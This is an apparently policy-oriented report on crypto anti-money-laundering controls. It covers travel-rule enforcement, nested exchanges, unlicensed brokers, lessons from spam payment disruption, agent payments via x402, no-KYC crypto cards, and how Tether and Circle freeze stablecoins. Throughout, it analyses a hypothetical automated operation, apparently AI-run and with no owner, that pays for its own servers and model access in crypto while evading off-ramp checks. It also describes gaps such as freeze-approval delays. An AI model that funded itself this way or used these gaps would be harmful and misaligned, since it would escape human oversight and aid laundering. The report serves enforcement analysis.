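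Binance, the largest exchange, once let customers trade small amounts without identifying themselves. BestMixer, a service that hid the origin of crypto, made thousands of transactions there at or just below the limit of two bitcoin. FATF describes both cases, and in both the exchange gained customers by checking less. Better detection of fake passports would not have helped much, because the exchange was not asking for passports.

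### Who enforces the travel rule

According to FATF's 2026 survey, 91 of 109 jurisdictions (83%) have passed laws to apply the travel rule, up from 73% in 2025. Part of the increase comes from fewer jurisdictions answering the question. The number with a law rose from 85 to 91, while the number that answered fell from 117 to 109. If 117 had answered again and still only 91 had a law, the share would have been 78%.

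Another 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's global network did not answer the survey, and FATF assumes that they have made no progress. The 91 with a law are 44% of the network, but this figure is too pessimistic because some countries ban crypto businesses and have less need of the rule. FATF says that the jurisdictions with the most important crypto sectors make up about 97% of the world market. Gaps in very small markets matter little to ordinary traders but can still help launderers, who need only one exchange that will accept the money.

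Enforcement is further behind. Of the 91 jurisdictions with a law, 55 (60%) have not issued findings or taken any other supervisory action over the travel rule, although FATF describes this as "almost half" in its summary. Many of the laws are recent, and some supervisors may be working with companies informally before punishing anyone. The survey also relies on what governments report about themselves. For example, 73% of respondents said they require crypto businesses to get a licence or register, but FATF's assessors found this requirement satisfactory in only 40% of the jurisdictions they examined. Some of those assessments are probably out of date, but the difference is large.

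The travel rule also needs a cooperative company at each end. If 83% of exchanges followed it and transfers connected exchanges at random, both companies would comply in only about 69% of transfers:

0.83 × 0.83 ≈ 0.69

Criminals do not choose exchanges at random, so the share would be lower for their transfers. Even a complete message can contain a mule's name. The rule then helps the police decide whom to question first, but it does not stop the payment.

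### Exchanges inside other exchanges

An offshore exchange serves customers in countries other than the one where it is based. Some do so lawfully, and some misunderstand the rules. Others choose countries with weak supervision and advertise how little they ask of customers. Asking for little also saves them money, which lets them charge less.

Exchanges like these still need buyers for their customers' crypto and a connection to ordinary money. They can get both by becoming a nested exchange, which opens an account at a licensed exchange and passes its customers' trades through it. Nesting can be legitimate, since a small exchange may openly use a larger one to get better prices, and banks have similar arrangements with one another. But it lets unchecked customers through when the licensed exchange does not know who is using the account. If a nested exchange has 2,000 customers who each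 move 500 dollars a month, a million dollars a month passes through an account for which the licensed exchange may have checked only one name.

Binance allowed large trading firms to open subaccounts for their own clients, and at first it did not check those clients properly. Suex and Garantex, two exchanges that the US Treasury has sanctioned, operated inside Binance this way. FATF describes offshore exchanges that accept customers in India with little or no identity checking. They take deposits through ordinary Indian payment systems and send withdrawals through locally registered exchanges. Indian companies connect these customers to ordinary money, but the offshore exchanges keep the customer records.

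Investigators have trouble getting customer records from exchanges. A French exchange told France's financial intelligence unit that a foreign branch of its group handled the customers in question. In several such cases, the branch was in a country with weak crypto regulation or none. Spanish investigators heard a similar explanation, but found that the supposed branch was an independent data-processing company with no crypto licence. The company disputed their right to ask for customer information.

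Stricter rules can also push honest customers offshore. After India raised taxes on crypto trading in 2022, a significant share of trading left Indian exchanges, according to analyses cited by FATF. Most of those customers were avoiding the tax rather than laundering money, but their added activity makes launderers on offshore exchanges harder to notice.

Nesting gives governments some power over companies they cannot license. A nested exchange depends on an account with its host, which the host can close, though the exchange may then find another host. Governments can also order banks and payment firms to close an exchange's accounts, and they have warned the public, had apps removed from app stores and prosecuted owners. However, only 39 of the 114 jurisdictions that answered FATF's question on licensing require both local exchanges and certain offshore exchanges to get a licence or register.

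### Unlicensed brokers

An over-the-counter broker buys and sells crypto directly with customers instead of running a public market. Some brokers have licences and check their customers, but others ask few questions and pay in cash or by transfer from bank accounts that may belong to money mules.

Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered more than 82 billion dollars in crypto in 2025, up from 10 billion in 2020. Chinese-language laundering networks, which include many such brokers, handled 16.1 billion of it, or about 20%. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that these networks had nearly 1,800 active wallets, up from a handful a few years earlier. Some of this growth may come from better detection, because Chainalysis can count only the wallets it has identified.

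According to The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* (2026), Chinese money-laundering networks advertise on the messaging service Telegram and use "guarantee" platforms, which are marketplaces that hold payments in escrow so that strangers can do business without trusting each other. These platforms may matter for automated crime because a program cannot easily build a personal relationship with a broker, but it could use a marketplace that makes one unnecessary. There is no public case of a program doing so without a person's help.

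A bank may notice a broker who pays by transfer, because few private customers send money to dozens of strangers. Brokers who deal in cash avoid this. Both kinds take a cut. If a broker took 15% (an invented rate) of the 100,000 dollars in the running example, the operation would lose 15,000 dollars, or seven and a half months of its bills, which is a serious expense but not enough to end it.

### How banks damaged the spam trade

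Governments and companies faced a similar problem in the early 2000s and 2010s, when spam email advertised pills, fake watches and pirated software. Defenders spent most of their effort on blocking messages and closing websites. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) examined which part of the spam business would be hardest for sellers to replace.

For the 2011 paper "Click Trajectories", researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010 and visited the sites to find out which sales organisation was behind each one. They then placed more than 100 orders, using a different prepaid Visa card for each. The card issuer's records identified the bank that received the money for 76 purchases, and there were only 13 such banks. When the results were weighted by how much spam advertised each organisation, three banks handled the payments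 for over 95% of the goods.

Other parts of the business were concentrated too. A single Russian company had registered almost 40% of the domain names. But a seller could buy a new domain name for less than a dollar and rent a server for as little as 30 dollars a month, so closing a domain or server account achieved little. Sellers also needed a merchant account to accept card payments. A new one took days or weeks to set up, and few banks were willing to open one for this kind of business. When Levchenko and colleagues placed more orders over the next four months, many sellers had changed banks, but only one new bank had appeared.

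McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, studied what happened when brand owners acted on this idea. The brand owners had started to place test orders, identify the seller's bank and complain to the card networks, which could fine the bank. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales organisations for two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. They attempted 676 purchases, and the 429 that succeeded went through 30 banks. They also had data on about 170 of the complaints. Nearly all the accounts that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days.

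The table shows what happened to the next test purchase after a seller stopped using an account.

| Next test purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually forced sellers to change banks, but in these figures they barely raised the share of sellers that stopped taking payments. After a complaint, no later purchase succeeded for 6 of 16 software accounts, but only 4 of 32 medicine accounts. Without a complaint, the share was 18% in both trades. The numbers are small and complaints were not assigned at random, so the table alone cannot prove that complaints drove anyone out of business.

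The sellers' own messages are stronger evidence. One software manufacturer had complained about every organisation that sold pirated software, and complained again whenever one of them found a new bank. Soon a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software sales programmes had closed. The campaign against medicine sellers was less complete, and most of them survived.

Sellers who had to change banks could lose money as well as time. Banks that accepted high-risk merchants commonly held back 10% of the merchants' revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines, and a seller who lost an account could lose this money. McCoy and colleagues put the loss at over a million dollars in many cases. The sellers' opponents spent a few tens of dollars on a test purchase.

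Some sellers adapted by dropping the complaining company's products, since only a brand's owner could object to its misuse. Others mislabelled their sales. In 2010 nearly 90% of the medicine purchases carried the correct category code, but in the last two months of the study about 70% carried a wrong one. A few sellers demanded photo identification to keep investigators out, but lost real customers too. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were still going through. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, later found that action against the payment accounts of services that knock websites offline for a fee could limit those services' operations.

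### Are crypto off-ramps as concentrated?

For each type of crime, BlockSec traced money from the addresses it had linked to that crime in 2025 until the money reached a service BlockSec could identify. On Tron, a blockchain that criminals often use to send USDT, 80% of the money from scams went to centralised exchanges, which are run by companies. HTX received 26%, Binance 24% and Kraken 12%, a total of 62%. Huione, a Cambodian group that the US Treasury has named as a key laundering hub, received less than 3%.

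Exchanges received about 77% of the money from drug trafficking and from terrorist financing on Tron. On the Ethereum blockchain, centralised exchanges received only 10% of the money from scams and less than 2% of the money from hacks, excluding North Korean hackers, whom BlockSec counted separately. Most of the money from hacks went first to exchanges that run as programs, to mixers (services that pool many people's crypto to hide where it came from), or to other services on the blockchain.

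The Ethereum figures probably understate how much money eventually reaches an exchange. BlockSec stopped following the money at the first service it could identify, so funds that passed through a mixer and reached Binance a week later would count as going to the mixer. The Tron figures probably overstate the exchanges' role, because money that reaches an exchange account may belong to a nested exchange or a broker who serves criminals. BlockSec would record such a payment under Binance, while Chainalysis might attribute it to a laundering network. This could explain why BlockSec finds that exchanges receive most of the scam money on Tron while Chainalysis finds that brokers are receiving a growing share.

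In a passage that Asia Times published, Chainalysis says that Chinese-language networks now launder more than 10% of the money stolen in "pig butchering" scams, in which the criminal wins the victim's trust over weeks before proposing a fake investment. It says that the use of centralised exchanges has steadily declined over the same period, and suggests that launderers may fear having their funds frozen. If this is right, the exchanges' controls deter some laundering but also move some of it to brokers.

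The first section's calculation of leverage used an invented reach of 80%, which BlockSec's figures can replace. On Tron, the measured reach of all centralised exchanges over scam money is also 80%, so with the same guesses for detection and speed, they would stop 10% of it. On Ethereum, they reach 10% of scam money and would stop just over 1%.

The guesses for detection and speed may be roughly right, because launderers would probably stop using exchanges if they could not withdraw most of their deposits. Better detection would therefore increase the amount stopped only until launderers moved elsewhere.

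This is where crypto differs most from spam. Spam sellers had to collect card payments from thousands of customers, so they needed a bank that Visa or Mastercard would accept. A thief who holds 100,000 USDT needs only one buyer. The thief also has less to lose when an account closes, because exchanges do not normally hold back a share of a customer's money for months. If the owner in the running example had 10,000 USDT at an exchange when it froze the account, the owner would lose at most $10,000, or five months of the operation's bills. The other 90,000 USDT would still be at an address the exchange does not control.

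## Can an automated operation live without ordinary money?

An automated operation can probably pay its bills without holding ordinary money. Some suppliers accept stablecoins, and crypto cards can pay many of the others. The people behind such operations usually want dollars or euros eventually, so they still need an exchange, bank or broker that will deal with them. Controls on converting crypto to ordinary money can therefore take away much of a criminal's profit while doing little to stop the software.

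### Profit and running costs

To fund itself, an automated operation only has to pay for what its software needs to keep working, mainly computing, an AI model and data. Anyone taking a profit from it has to turn the proceeds into things they want, and landlords and car dealers rarely accept USDT.

If every exchange, bank and broker refused to deal with the owner in the running example, the owner would have 100,000 USDT but few ways to use it personally. The software could still run for 50 months if the hosting company and the model provider accepted crypto. Off-ramps would keep some indirect influence, because an owner who cannot collect the profit has less reason to keep the operation going. They would not have this influence over software without an owner.

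People's demand for cash is large. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, reports that Hong Kong shops that swap crypto for cash handled at least $2.5 billion in crypto in one year. Crystal, a company that traces blockchain payments, made the estimate without knowing who the customers were, and some were probably sending money home to relatives. BlockSec's finding that 80% of scam money on Tron went to exchanges also suggests that most scammers want ordinary money. Services that convert crypto to ordinary money do not have comparable control over what software spends on itself, and that spending could be close to zero.

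### How software pays for a web service

Several companies have launched standards that let software pay for things. The best documented is x402, which Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed and the non-profit Linux Foundation now looks after. It makes payment part of an ordinary web request by using "402 Payment Required", a response code that web servers had rarely used. The table follows an agent buying a five-cent answer from an AI model.

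| Step | What happens | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent asks the seller's server for an answer | The seller, who could insist on a registered account |
| Price | The server returns code 402 and a price of five cents | The seller |
| Signature | The agent signs an authorisation to transfer five cents and repeats the request | The wallet company, if the wallet is hosted |
| Settlement | A firm called a facilitator checks the signature, sends the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee | The facilitator, or the token's issuer if it has frozen the address |
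| Access | The server sends the answer | The seller |

The seller has three chances to refuse a customer but little reason to, since the customer is paying and the seller may know only their crypto address. No company takes part in signing a payment from an unhosted wallet. Wu (2026) notes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that most agents that make payments have spending limits and a list of approved actions. The owner normally sets these limits to guard against the agent's mistakes, and a criminal owner could leave them out.

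The facilitator is better placed to refuse. Coinbase runs one that declines payments involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses, and it has processed more than 100 million transactions worth $28 million. This is about half of the x402 payments TRM Labs has counted, though the two counts may cover different periods. The seller chooses the facilitator, so an agent that Coinbase turns away would have to find a seller that uses a different one. Other facilitators exist because the standard is open. According to Fireblocks' *x402 ecosystem*, any compliant facilitator can settle any compliant payment, and Fireblocks' *x402 facilitator overview* describes free software that lets a seller act as its own facilitator. Such a seller can skip the screening.

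A bank can hold an unusual payment while an employee looks at it. Hodge (2026) points out in *Who's Actually Paying?*, a TRM Labs analysis, that with x402 the agent signs the transfer and the facilitator submits it with no review in between. Any check therefore has to run automatically before the payment settles.

### A small market that depends on one issuer

Harvey's *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report from the crypto firm Keyrock, estimates that agents made 176 million payments worth 73 million dollars between May 2025 and April 2026. Of these, 98.6% were in USDC, Circle's stablecoin. Coinbase, which helped create the x402 payment protocol, collaborated on the report.

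Newer figures for total value are lower. Hodge counted 198.9 million payments from May 2025 to September 2026, worth 52.7 million dollars, with 99.6% of that value in USDC. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted figure of 15 million dollars over 109.6 million transactions. Hodge's total is lower than Harvey's even though it covers a longer period, so the difference must come from what each counted. Hodge included only payments through known facilitators on three blockchains.

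Most of these payments may not come from AI agents. Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left 25.6 million dollars. Hodge then applied a looser test, which counted any payer whose small, varying payments suggested it might be an agent, and a stricter one, which also required months of activity and other signs. By these tests, agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining amount, or roughly 150,000 to 1.9 million dollars over 16 months. The true share could be higher, because an agent that keeps buying the same service at the same price would look like an ordinary script. Even so, Harvey's 73 million dollars is a poor measure of how much agents spend.

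Stablecoins dominate because the payments are tiny. Harvey found that 76% were under 30 cents, which is roughly the fixed fee on a card payment. If the operation in the running example spent its 1,800 dollars a month for an AI model in five-cent payments, it would make 36,000 payments. Card fees at 30 cents each would total 10,800 dollars, while blockchain fees at Harvey's figure of 0.0001 dollars each would total 3.60 dollars. In practice, a card customer would avoid most of these fees by paying once a month.

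Nearly all the payments are in USDC, so the market depends on Circle, which can freeze the tokens at an address. Harvey worries about what would happen to honest users if Circle ran into trouble, but the same dependence helps enforcement. A payer who switches facilitators still depends on Circle, and no company runs x402 itself, so Circle is the closest thing this market has to a hub like SWIFT.

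Circle would first have to notice the payer, however. The running example involves 36,000 five-cent payments a month, or about 50 an hour. Hodge observes that payments like these fall below nearly every threshold for value and exceed nearly every threshold for number, so controls designed for people's spending give the wrong result on both measures. A rule that flagged addresses for making many tiny payments would catch mostly honest software.

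Circle's power also covers only money that is in USDC at the time. The operation in the running example holds USDT, so it would have to swap some for USDC to pay most x402 sellers, and Tether could still freeze the rest. An agent could also keep its savings in a token with no issuer, such as bitcoin. Wu cites an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, gave 36 AI models open-ended choices about money. The models chose stablecoins for payments 53% of the time and bitcoin for long-term savings 79% of the time.

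### Crypto cards

Many suppliers do not accept crypto. A crypto card converts the holder's tokens into ordinary money at the moment of purchase, and the payment usually runs over Visa's or Mastercard's network. The shop receives dollars or euros and sees an ordinary card payment. This makes the card a small off-ramp, though the holder may never need an account at an exchange or a bank.

The cards have honest uses, such as letting people in countries with unstable currencies save and spend in dollars. But an investigation by The Economist in September 2026 found that many providers make no serious effort to check who their customers are. The Italian version, Corriere del Ticino's *«Criptocarte» senza controlli, così prosperano i traffici illeciti* (2026), reports that spending on cards linked to stablecoins passed 1.1 billion dollars in August, triple the amount a year earlier. China Money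 Network's English summary reports that some providers advertised their weak or missing identity checks. Other providers capped payments to certain sellers.

The investigation matters for automated crime because some customers were people in China using crypto cards to pay for American AI models whose developers do not sell there. In September, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using 5,000 accounts, some of them paid for with virtual cards, to query Claude 151 million times. Alibaba has not responded. A virtual card need not be a crypto card, so the accusation is better evidence that a model provider learns little about a customer from a card payment.

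Other investigators have found similar gaps. The New York Times' *How a cryptocurrency helps criminals launder money and evade sanctions* describes how a reporter got a payment card from a Telegram bot without the usual checks. *Crypto payment cards and financial crime risks* (Hamad, 2026) covers almost 100 card providers. Researchers at Crystal registered accounts to see what each provider asked for, and about 68% asked for nothing or collected details without verifying them. Some countries allow lighter checks, typically for accounts that move less than 1,000 dollars.

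Weak checks do not mean that most customers are criminals. Hamad traced 1.16 billion dollars paid into the providers' wallets and classed about 162 million of it as high-risk, 95% of which was linked to gambling. Money that Crystal linked to theft, scams, sanctions and other serious categories was less than 10 million dollars, under 1% of all the money traced. The real figure is probably higher because tracing misses unidentified addresses.

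Crystal Intelligence's *Crypto card services double in five months* (2026) counts about 250 crypto card providers in September, up from nearly 100 in April, though part of the increase may come from a longer search. Of the 150 new ones, 47 work with unhosted wallets, so money can reach the card without passing through an exchange's checks. The card company can still run its own checks. One Hong Kong service stopped a deposit partly linked to Huione's payment business, apparently because it failed screening, but customer support then suggested that the customer send money from an exchange instead.

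### What Visa and Mastercard can do

Visa and Mastercard rarely deal with a crypto card provider directly. The provider works through an issuing bank or another licensed member of the network, and that member is responsible for identity checks. The network can set rules for its members and punish those that break them, as it did when brand owners complained about banks that processed payments for spammers.

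Investigators can identify a card's issuer from the first digits of its number, known as the BIN. Hamad found 32 pairings of a BIN with a provider that makes no identity checks. Seven providers shared one BIN, and one group of issuers accounted for more of the cards than any other. Action against a few issuers could therefore close many of the cards at once. If the card network shut down the most widely shared BIN, it would remove 7 of the 32 pairings, or 22%, but a criminal who needs one working card would still have plenty to choose from.

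Some issuers may not know who holds their cards. Mikula (2026), in *"No KYC" Crypto Cards Tap Corporate Issuing Loopholes*, reported that some providers use company cards. The bank checks the company, which then gives the cards to individuals nobody has checked, much as a nested exchange brings unknown customers into a licensed one. Visbanking, which sells data to banks, describes a similar card that worked until a journalist asked about it, although the issuing bank said it had no tolerance for programmes without identity checks.

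Brand owners had a commercial reason to keep making test purchases and complaining about spam. Nobody has an equally strong reason to do this for crypto cards, though AI companies may if the cards let people buy access to models in breach of the companies' terms. The card networks earn money when crypto cards spread. Visa's *Crypto card activity rebounds, expands globally* (Copic, 2026) presents their growth as a sign of renewed consumer interest, and PYMNTS's *Stripe to Extend Stablecoin Cards to 100 Countries by Year End* (2026) reports plans for much wider availability. Visa and Mastercard have also admitted some start-up card issuers as members, according to China Money Network. This gives the networks direct power over these companies but removes a bank that might have checked them.

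FintecDaily's *646 张加密卡测评* (2026), a Chinese review of 646 crypto cards, found 52 that had closed, were about to close, or had suspended service in 2025 or 2026. It rated 91 cards that were still available as high-risk, for reasons such as missing identity checks, sale through Telegram bots, or an undisclosed issuer.

### Paying the 2,000 dollars

The operation in the running example could try to pay for its 200-dollar server and 1,800-dollar AI model directly in crypto. Some networks rent out computers and AI models for crypto tokens, and Wu's figures show that these networks are small but large enough for one such customer. Akash, which rents out computing, earned about a million dollars in the first quarter of 2025, although its revenue fell afterwards. The server payment would be less than a thousandth of Akash's monthly revenue at that time.

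These networks may not stay cheap. Chutes, which sells access to AI models, pays the owners of the computers it uses 20 to 40 times as much in newly issued tokens as it earns from customers. If that subsidy shrank, customers would have to pay more or some of the owners would leave. A fivefold rise in the operation's model bill would raise its total costs to 9,200 dollars a month, so its 100,000 dollars would last about 11 months instead of 50.

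Paying a seller 1,800 dollars a month through x402 would probably not draw attention to the operation. The payments would make up about 0.1% of the commerce left after Hodge's first screening, which averages about 1.6 million dollars a month. They would be a conspicuous share of the 5,000 to 11,000 dollars a month that Hodge attributes to agents, but scripts and agents leave the same record, so an investigator could not tell which part of the total to search.

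The operation could instead use a crypto card to pay mainstream suppliers. A card with a 1,000-dollar limit would cover the server but not the model. A supplier might still ask who the customer is, and could close the account even if every payment went through.

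## How does a stablecoin issuer freeze money, and who can order it?

A stablecoin issuer freezes money by adding an address to a list inside the coin's program, which then blocks transfers of that address's tokens. The issuer does not need the owner's keys or name, so a freeze works as well against software with an unhosted wallet as against a person. Courts and sanctions authorities can order any issuer under their jurisdiction to freeze an address. Without an order, the issuer decides. Tether acts on police requests, while Circle says it waits for an authority to direct it.

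### How a freeze works

A stablecoin is a smart contract that keeps a table of addresses and the number of tokens each one holds. If the operation in the running example pays a supplier 2,000 USDT, the contract lowers the operation's balance from 100,000 to 98,000 and raises the supplier's by 2,000. The tokens exist only as entries in this table. A token owner's keys can request transfers, but a few of the contract's functions work only with the issuer's keys.

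BlockSec describes three of these functions in USDT's contract. The first, addBlackList, adds an address to the list of frozen addresses. The tokens still appear in the wallet, but the contract rejects any attempt to send them. BlockSec writes that a frozen address cannot receive USDT either, but the published code on Ethereum checks only the sender. A fraud victim who has not heard about the freeze can still send USDT there, where it gets stuck. The second function, removeBlackList, lifts the freeze.

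The third, destroyBlackFunds, erases the balance of a frozen address. Tether can then create the same number of new tokens and send them to a victim or a government. The table shows each step for the running example, with an invented total supply of one million USDT.

| Step | Operation's address | Government's address | Total supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the freeze | 100,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
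| After the freeze | 100,000, which cannot move | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| After destruction | 0 | 0 | 900,000 |
| After reissue | 0 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

Tether keeps the dollars that back frozen tokens and still earns interest on them. At a hypothetical rate of 4%, it would earn 4,000 dollars a year on the reserves behind the frozen 100,000 USDT. An issuer therefore has little financial reason to reissue frozen tokens quickly.

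USDC's contract on Ethereum has a function called blacklist, which stops an address from sending or receiving USDC. Another function lifts the freeze, and a third lets approved companies create new tokens. But the contract has no function that erases a frozen balance.

For both coins, the issuer freezes an address rather than particular tokens, which have no serial numbers. If the operation had sent 60,000 USDT to a second address an hour before the freeze, Tether would have frozen only the remaining 40,000 and would have needed to freeze the second address separately.

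### Who holds the keys

USDT's contract gives all of these powers to a single owner address, but several Tether officials must approve each use of it. On Tron, one official submits the request to freeze an address, and the freeze takes effect only when a second official confirms it. Without this rule, a dishonest employee or a thief with one stolen key could ruin the coin by freezing any holder's savings or creating unlimited tokens.

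The first request to freeze tokens is visible on the public ledger before the second approval arrives. According to BlockSec, this gap has lasted up to 44 minutes, during which the holder can still move the tokens.

Circle's contract gives different powers to different addresses. One address can freeze but cannot create tokens, and each address that creates tokens has a limit. A thief with the freezing key could cause a lot of trouble but could not create tokens, so Circle can require fewer approvals for a freeze without endangering the whole supply. The ledger does not show how many Circle employees must approve using the key.

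### Freezing and seizing

Tether can freeze an address on request, which holds the money where it is. Seizing the money means destroying the tokens and reissuing them to a government, which BlockSec says typically requires a court order.

In the United States, prosecutors often get an order to freeze stablecoins through civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against property instead of a person. In June 2025, for example, they filed *United States v. Approximately 225,364,961 USDT* over the proceeds of investment fraud. Prosecutors have to show that the money is connected to a crime, but they do not have to convict its owner or know who the owner is. Civil forfeiture is therefore well suited to money controlled by software that nobody directs. Anyone with a claim to the money can contest the case, but software cannot appear in court, so the government would probably win by default.

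Forfeiture through the courts is slow. In a proposed rule for stablecoin issuers, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), the US Treasury's money laundering office (FinCEN) and sanctions office (OFAC) cite several forfeiture cases. In one of them, prosecutors sued in November 2024 to take more than $5.5 million in stablecoins that they linked to drug trafficking. The court gave a default judgment in February 2026, more than 14 months later. Without a freeze, a holder could move the money long before a court ruled.

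If the operation in the running example has all its money at the frozen address, the freeze prevents it from paying next month's 2,000 dollars, even if no court ever orders a seizure. The seizure matters more to the victim, who gets nothing back from a freeze alone.

### Why Tether acts on requests

Tether has not published a step-by-step freezing policy, but BlockSec has reconstructed one from the company's statements and blockchain record. Tether may freeze an address after a verified request from any of more than 275 agencies in 59 jurisdictions. The agency must write from an official address and cite legal grounds, but it does not need a court order. In urgent cases, Tether has acted on an informal email and collected the formal documents later.

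Since December 2023, Tether has frozen any address on OFAC's sanctions list without waiting for a request. In 2024 it set up the T3 Financial Crime Unit with the Tron network and TRM Labs. Tether sometimes freezes addresses before the police ask if the unit's tracing links them to hacks, scams or terrorism.

When ICIJ reported that Huione had moved at least 1.4 billion dollars in USDT, Tether replied that it "unequivocally condemns the illegal use of stablecoins". Tether also has commercial reasons to cooperate, since criminals' use of USDT has long damaged its reputation and it needs American exchanges to keep offering the coin. BlockSec suggests that Tether may have frozen more addresses in July 2025 to show that it was ready for a new American law, though a large police operation could also explain the rise.

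No independent party checks a freeze request before Tether acts on it, which is the weakness of its approach. The holder gets no warning and cannot appeal before the freeze. With 59 jurisdictions involved, some requests may come from police forces that are corrupt or pursuing a political opponent, and Tether's staff have to recognise those requests. BlockSec sells address-screening software, so it has a reason to make freezes sound alarming, but Tether's code does allow freezes without notice.

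### Why Circle waits

On 1 April 2026, hackers stole about 285 million dollars from Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain. They converted much of it into USDC and moved about 232 million dollars to other blockchains through a transfer service run by Circle, which issues USDC. The transfers took about six hours, and Circle did not freeze the money, according to *Circle Under Fresh Pressure over Victim-Recovery Process in Stolen USDC Cases*. The thieves chose a coin that its issuer could freeze, which suggests they expected to move faster than any legal order. USDC may also have been the easiest coin to trade in such amounts.

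Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, told critics that the company can freeze a wallet "at the direction of law enforcement or the courts" (Gizmodo, 2026). He said that a private company freezing money at its own discretion would create a "moral quandary" (Fortune, 2026). In Blockworks' *Frozone of DeFi*, he says that Circle could act on its own initiative only if the law protected issuers from lawsuits when a suspected theft turned out to be someone moving their own money. In *Circle Explains Why It Didn't Freeze Stolen USDC* (Okoth, 2026), Circle's chief strategy officer, Dante Disparte, blames slow legal procedures.

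"At the direction of law enforcement" could mean a police request or a binding order, but Circle appears to mean an order. According to ICIJ, prosecutors in New York State complained to US senators in January 2026 that the company had refused to freeze USDC at the request of police without a court order.

Circle has also resisted returning stolen money. In Wisconsin, it refused a seizure warrant in a romance scam case, and it says it cannot technically carry out recovery orders, according to the article on victim recovery. USDC's code partly supports this, because the current version gives Circle no way to erase a frozen balance. But Circle can upgrade the code on Ethereum, so it could add that function.

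Circle could also leave the stolen tokens frozen and create new ones for the victim. FinCEN and OFAC say that some issuers reissue tokens to replace frozen ones. In the running example, the ledger would then show 200,000 tokens backed by 100,000 dollars, which is safe only if the original 100,000 tokens can never move again. If a court later lifted the freeze, Circle would owe the money twice.

Circle acted much faster after the hack of Binance in the autumn of 2026, when both it and Tether froze tokens within hours (Daodu, 2026, *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*). Circle froze 823 million dollars (Chowdhary, 2026, *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack*). A court in Abu Dhabi later ordered Circle and 17 other firms to keep the stolen tokens frozen (CoinLab, 2026, *Abu Dhabi court*). An authority may have directed Circle's original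 freeze, or Circle may have relaxed its position since April. If authorities did move that quickly, they did so for an unusually prominent victim, and someone who lost 100,000 dollars should not expect the same speed.

The table compares how the two companies respond to different requests.

| Who asks | What they ask for | Tether | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A police force without a court order | Freeze | Acts on a verified request | Has refused, according to prosecutors |
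| A tracing firm | Freeze | Sometimes acts before the police ask | Says it does not act at its own discretion |
| OFAC, by listing an address | Freeze | Acts under its own policy | Must act, as an American company |
| A court with power over the issuer | Freeze, or seizure and reissue | Destroys and reissues the tokens | Freezes, but says it cannot carry out recovery orders |

### Should an issuer act on suspicion?

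The best argument for Tether's practice is that a mistaken freeze can be undone, while a stolen token that reaches an unregulated exchange may be gone for good. Suppose an issuer freezes an honest person's 100,000 dollars for two weeks. At 5% interest a year, the delay costs that person about 192 dollars. Letting a thief escape costs the victim 100,000 dollars. If p is the chance that the money is stolen, a freeze is worthwhile when

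p × 100,000 > (1 − p) × 192

which holds for any p above about 0.2%, or one chance in 500.

An issuer that followed this rule could freeze hundreds of honest holders for every thief. Lost interest also understates the harm to a company that cannot pay its staff, or to a trader who needs the tokens that day to repay a loan. Circle's objection is mainly about who should make this decision and who should pay for mistakes. The legal protection that Allaire wants would leave honest holders to bear the cost of mistakes, with no right to sue the issuer.

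A freeze that expired after a few days unless a court or agency confirmed it would limit the harm to honest holders and still stop most fast transfers. It would work only if the police could get confirmation in that time.

### What American law requires

The US *GENIUS Act* became law on 18 July 2025 and takes effect on 18 January 2027. Stablecoin issuers licensed under it must be able to block, freeze and reject transactions that break federal or state law. They may issue coins only if they can and do obey any "lawful order".

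Congress defines a lawful order as a final and valid order, issued under federal law by a court or an authorised federal agency, to seize, freeze, burn (permanently remove from circulation) or prevent the transfer of a stablecoin. The order must identify the coins or accounts with "reasonable particularity" and be open to review or appeal.

FinCEN and OFAC's proposed rule would keep this wording, and the agencies say a blockchain address counts as an account. An order can therefore name an address without naming a person, which is essential when the holder may be software. An order against "all wallets used by this program" would probably be too vague, so investigators would have to identify each new address as the money moved.

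The proposal from FinCEN and OFAC would make it harder for Circle to say that it cannot return stolen money. It would require issuers to be able to burn tokens and reissue them to a wallet the government controls, which the agencies note federal courts regularly order. They add that issuers can burn tokens in different ways, which might allow Circle to freeze the old tokens permanently and create new ones.

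The definition of a lawful order leaves out orders under state law, so it probably doesn't cover the Wisconsin warrant. But issuers' separate duty to be able to block and freeze mentions state law, and FinCEN and OFAC expect issuers to be ready for state court orders too.

### Freezing without monitoring

FinCEN and OFAC would apply the freezing duties to the secondary market, where they believe most crime involving stablecoins takes place. A duty that covered only an issuer's direct customers would miss most criminals.

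However, issuers would not have to watch the secondary market for crime or decide whether a transfer is illegal. They would have to freeze money only when another law or an order requires it. They would not have to report suspicious transfers between strangers either. FinCEN considered requiring such reports but expected them to contain little information, because an issuer often has no names to report. It also feared that issuers would report far too much to protect themselves.

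In June 2026 the Treasury and the banking regulators proposed that stablecoin issuers identify only their direct customers. They rejected a worldwide duty to check every holder as unworkable, Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*.

OFAC, which enforces US sanctions, holds that an American issuer provides a service to sanctioned people if it lets them use its smart contract, even when they trade only with one another. It can fine an issuer that did not know, and had no reason to know, that it was dealing with sanctioned people. If North Korean hackers held the running example's 100,000 dollars in USDC at an address OFAC had not listed, Circle could still be liable for letting them move it.

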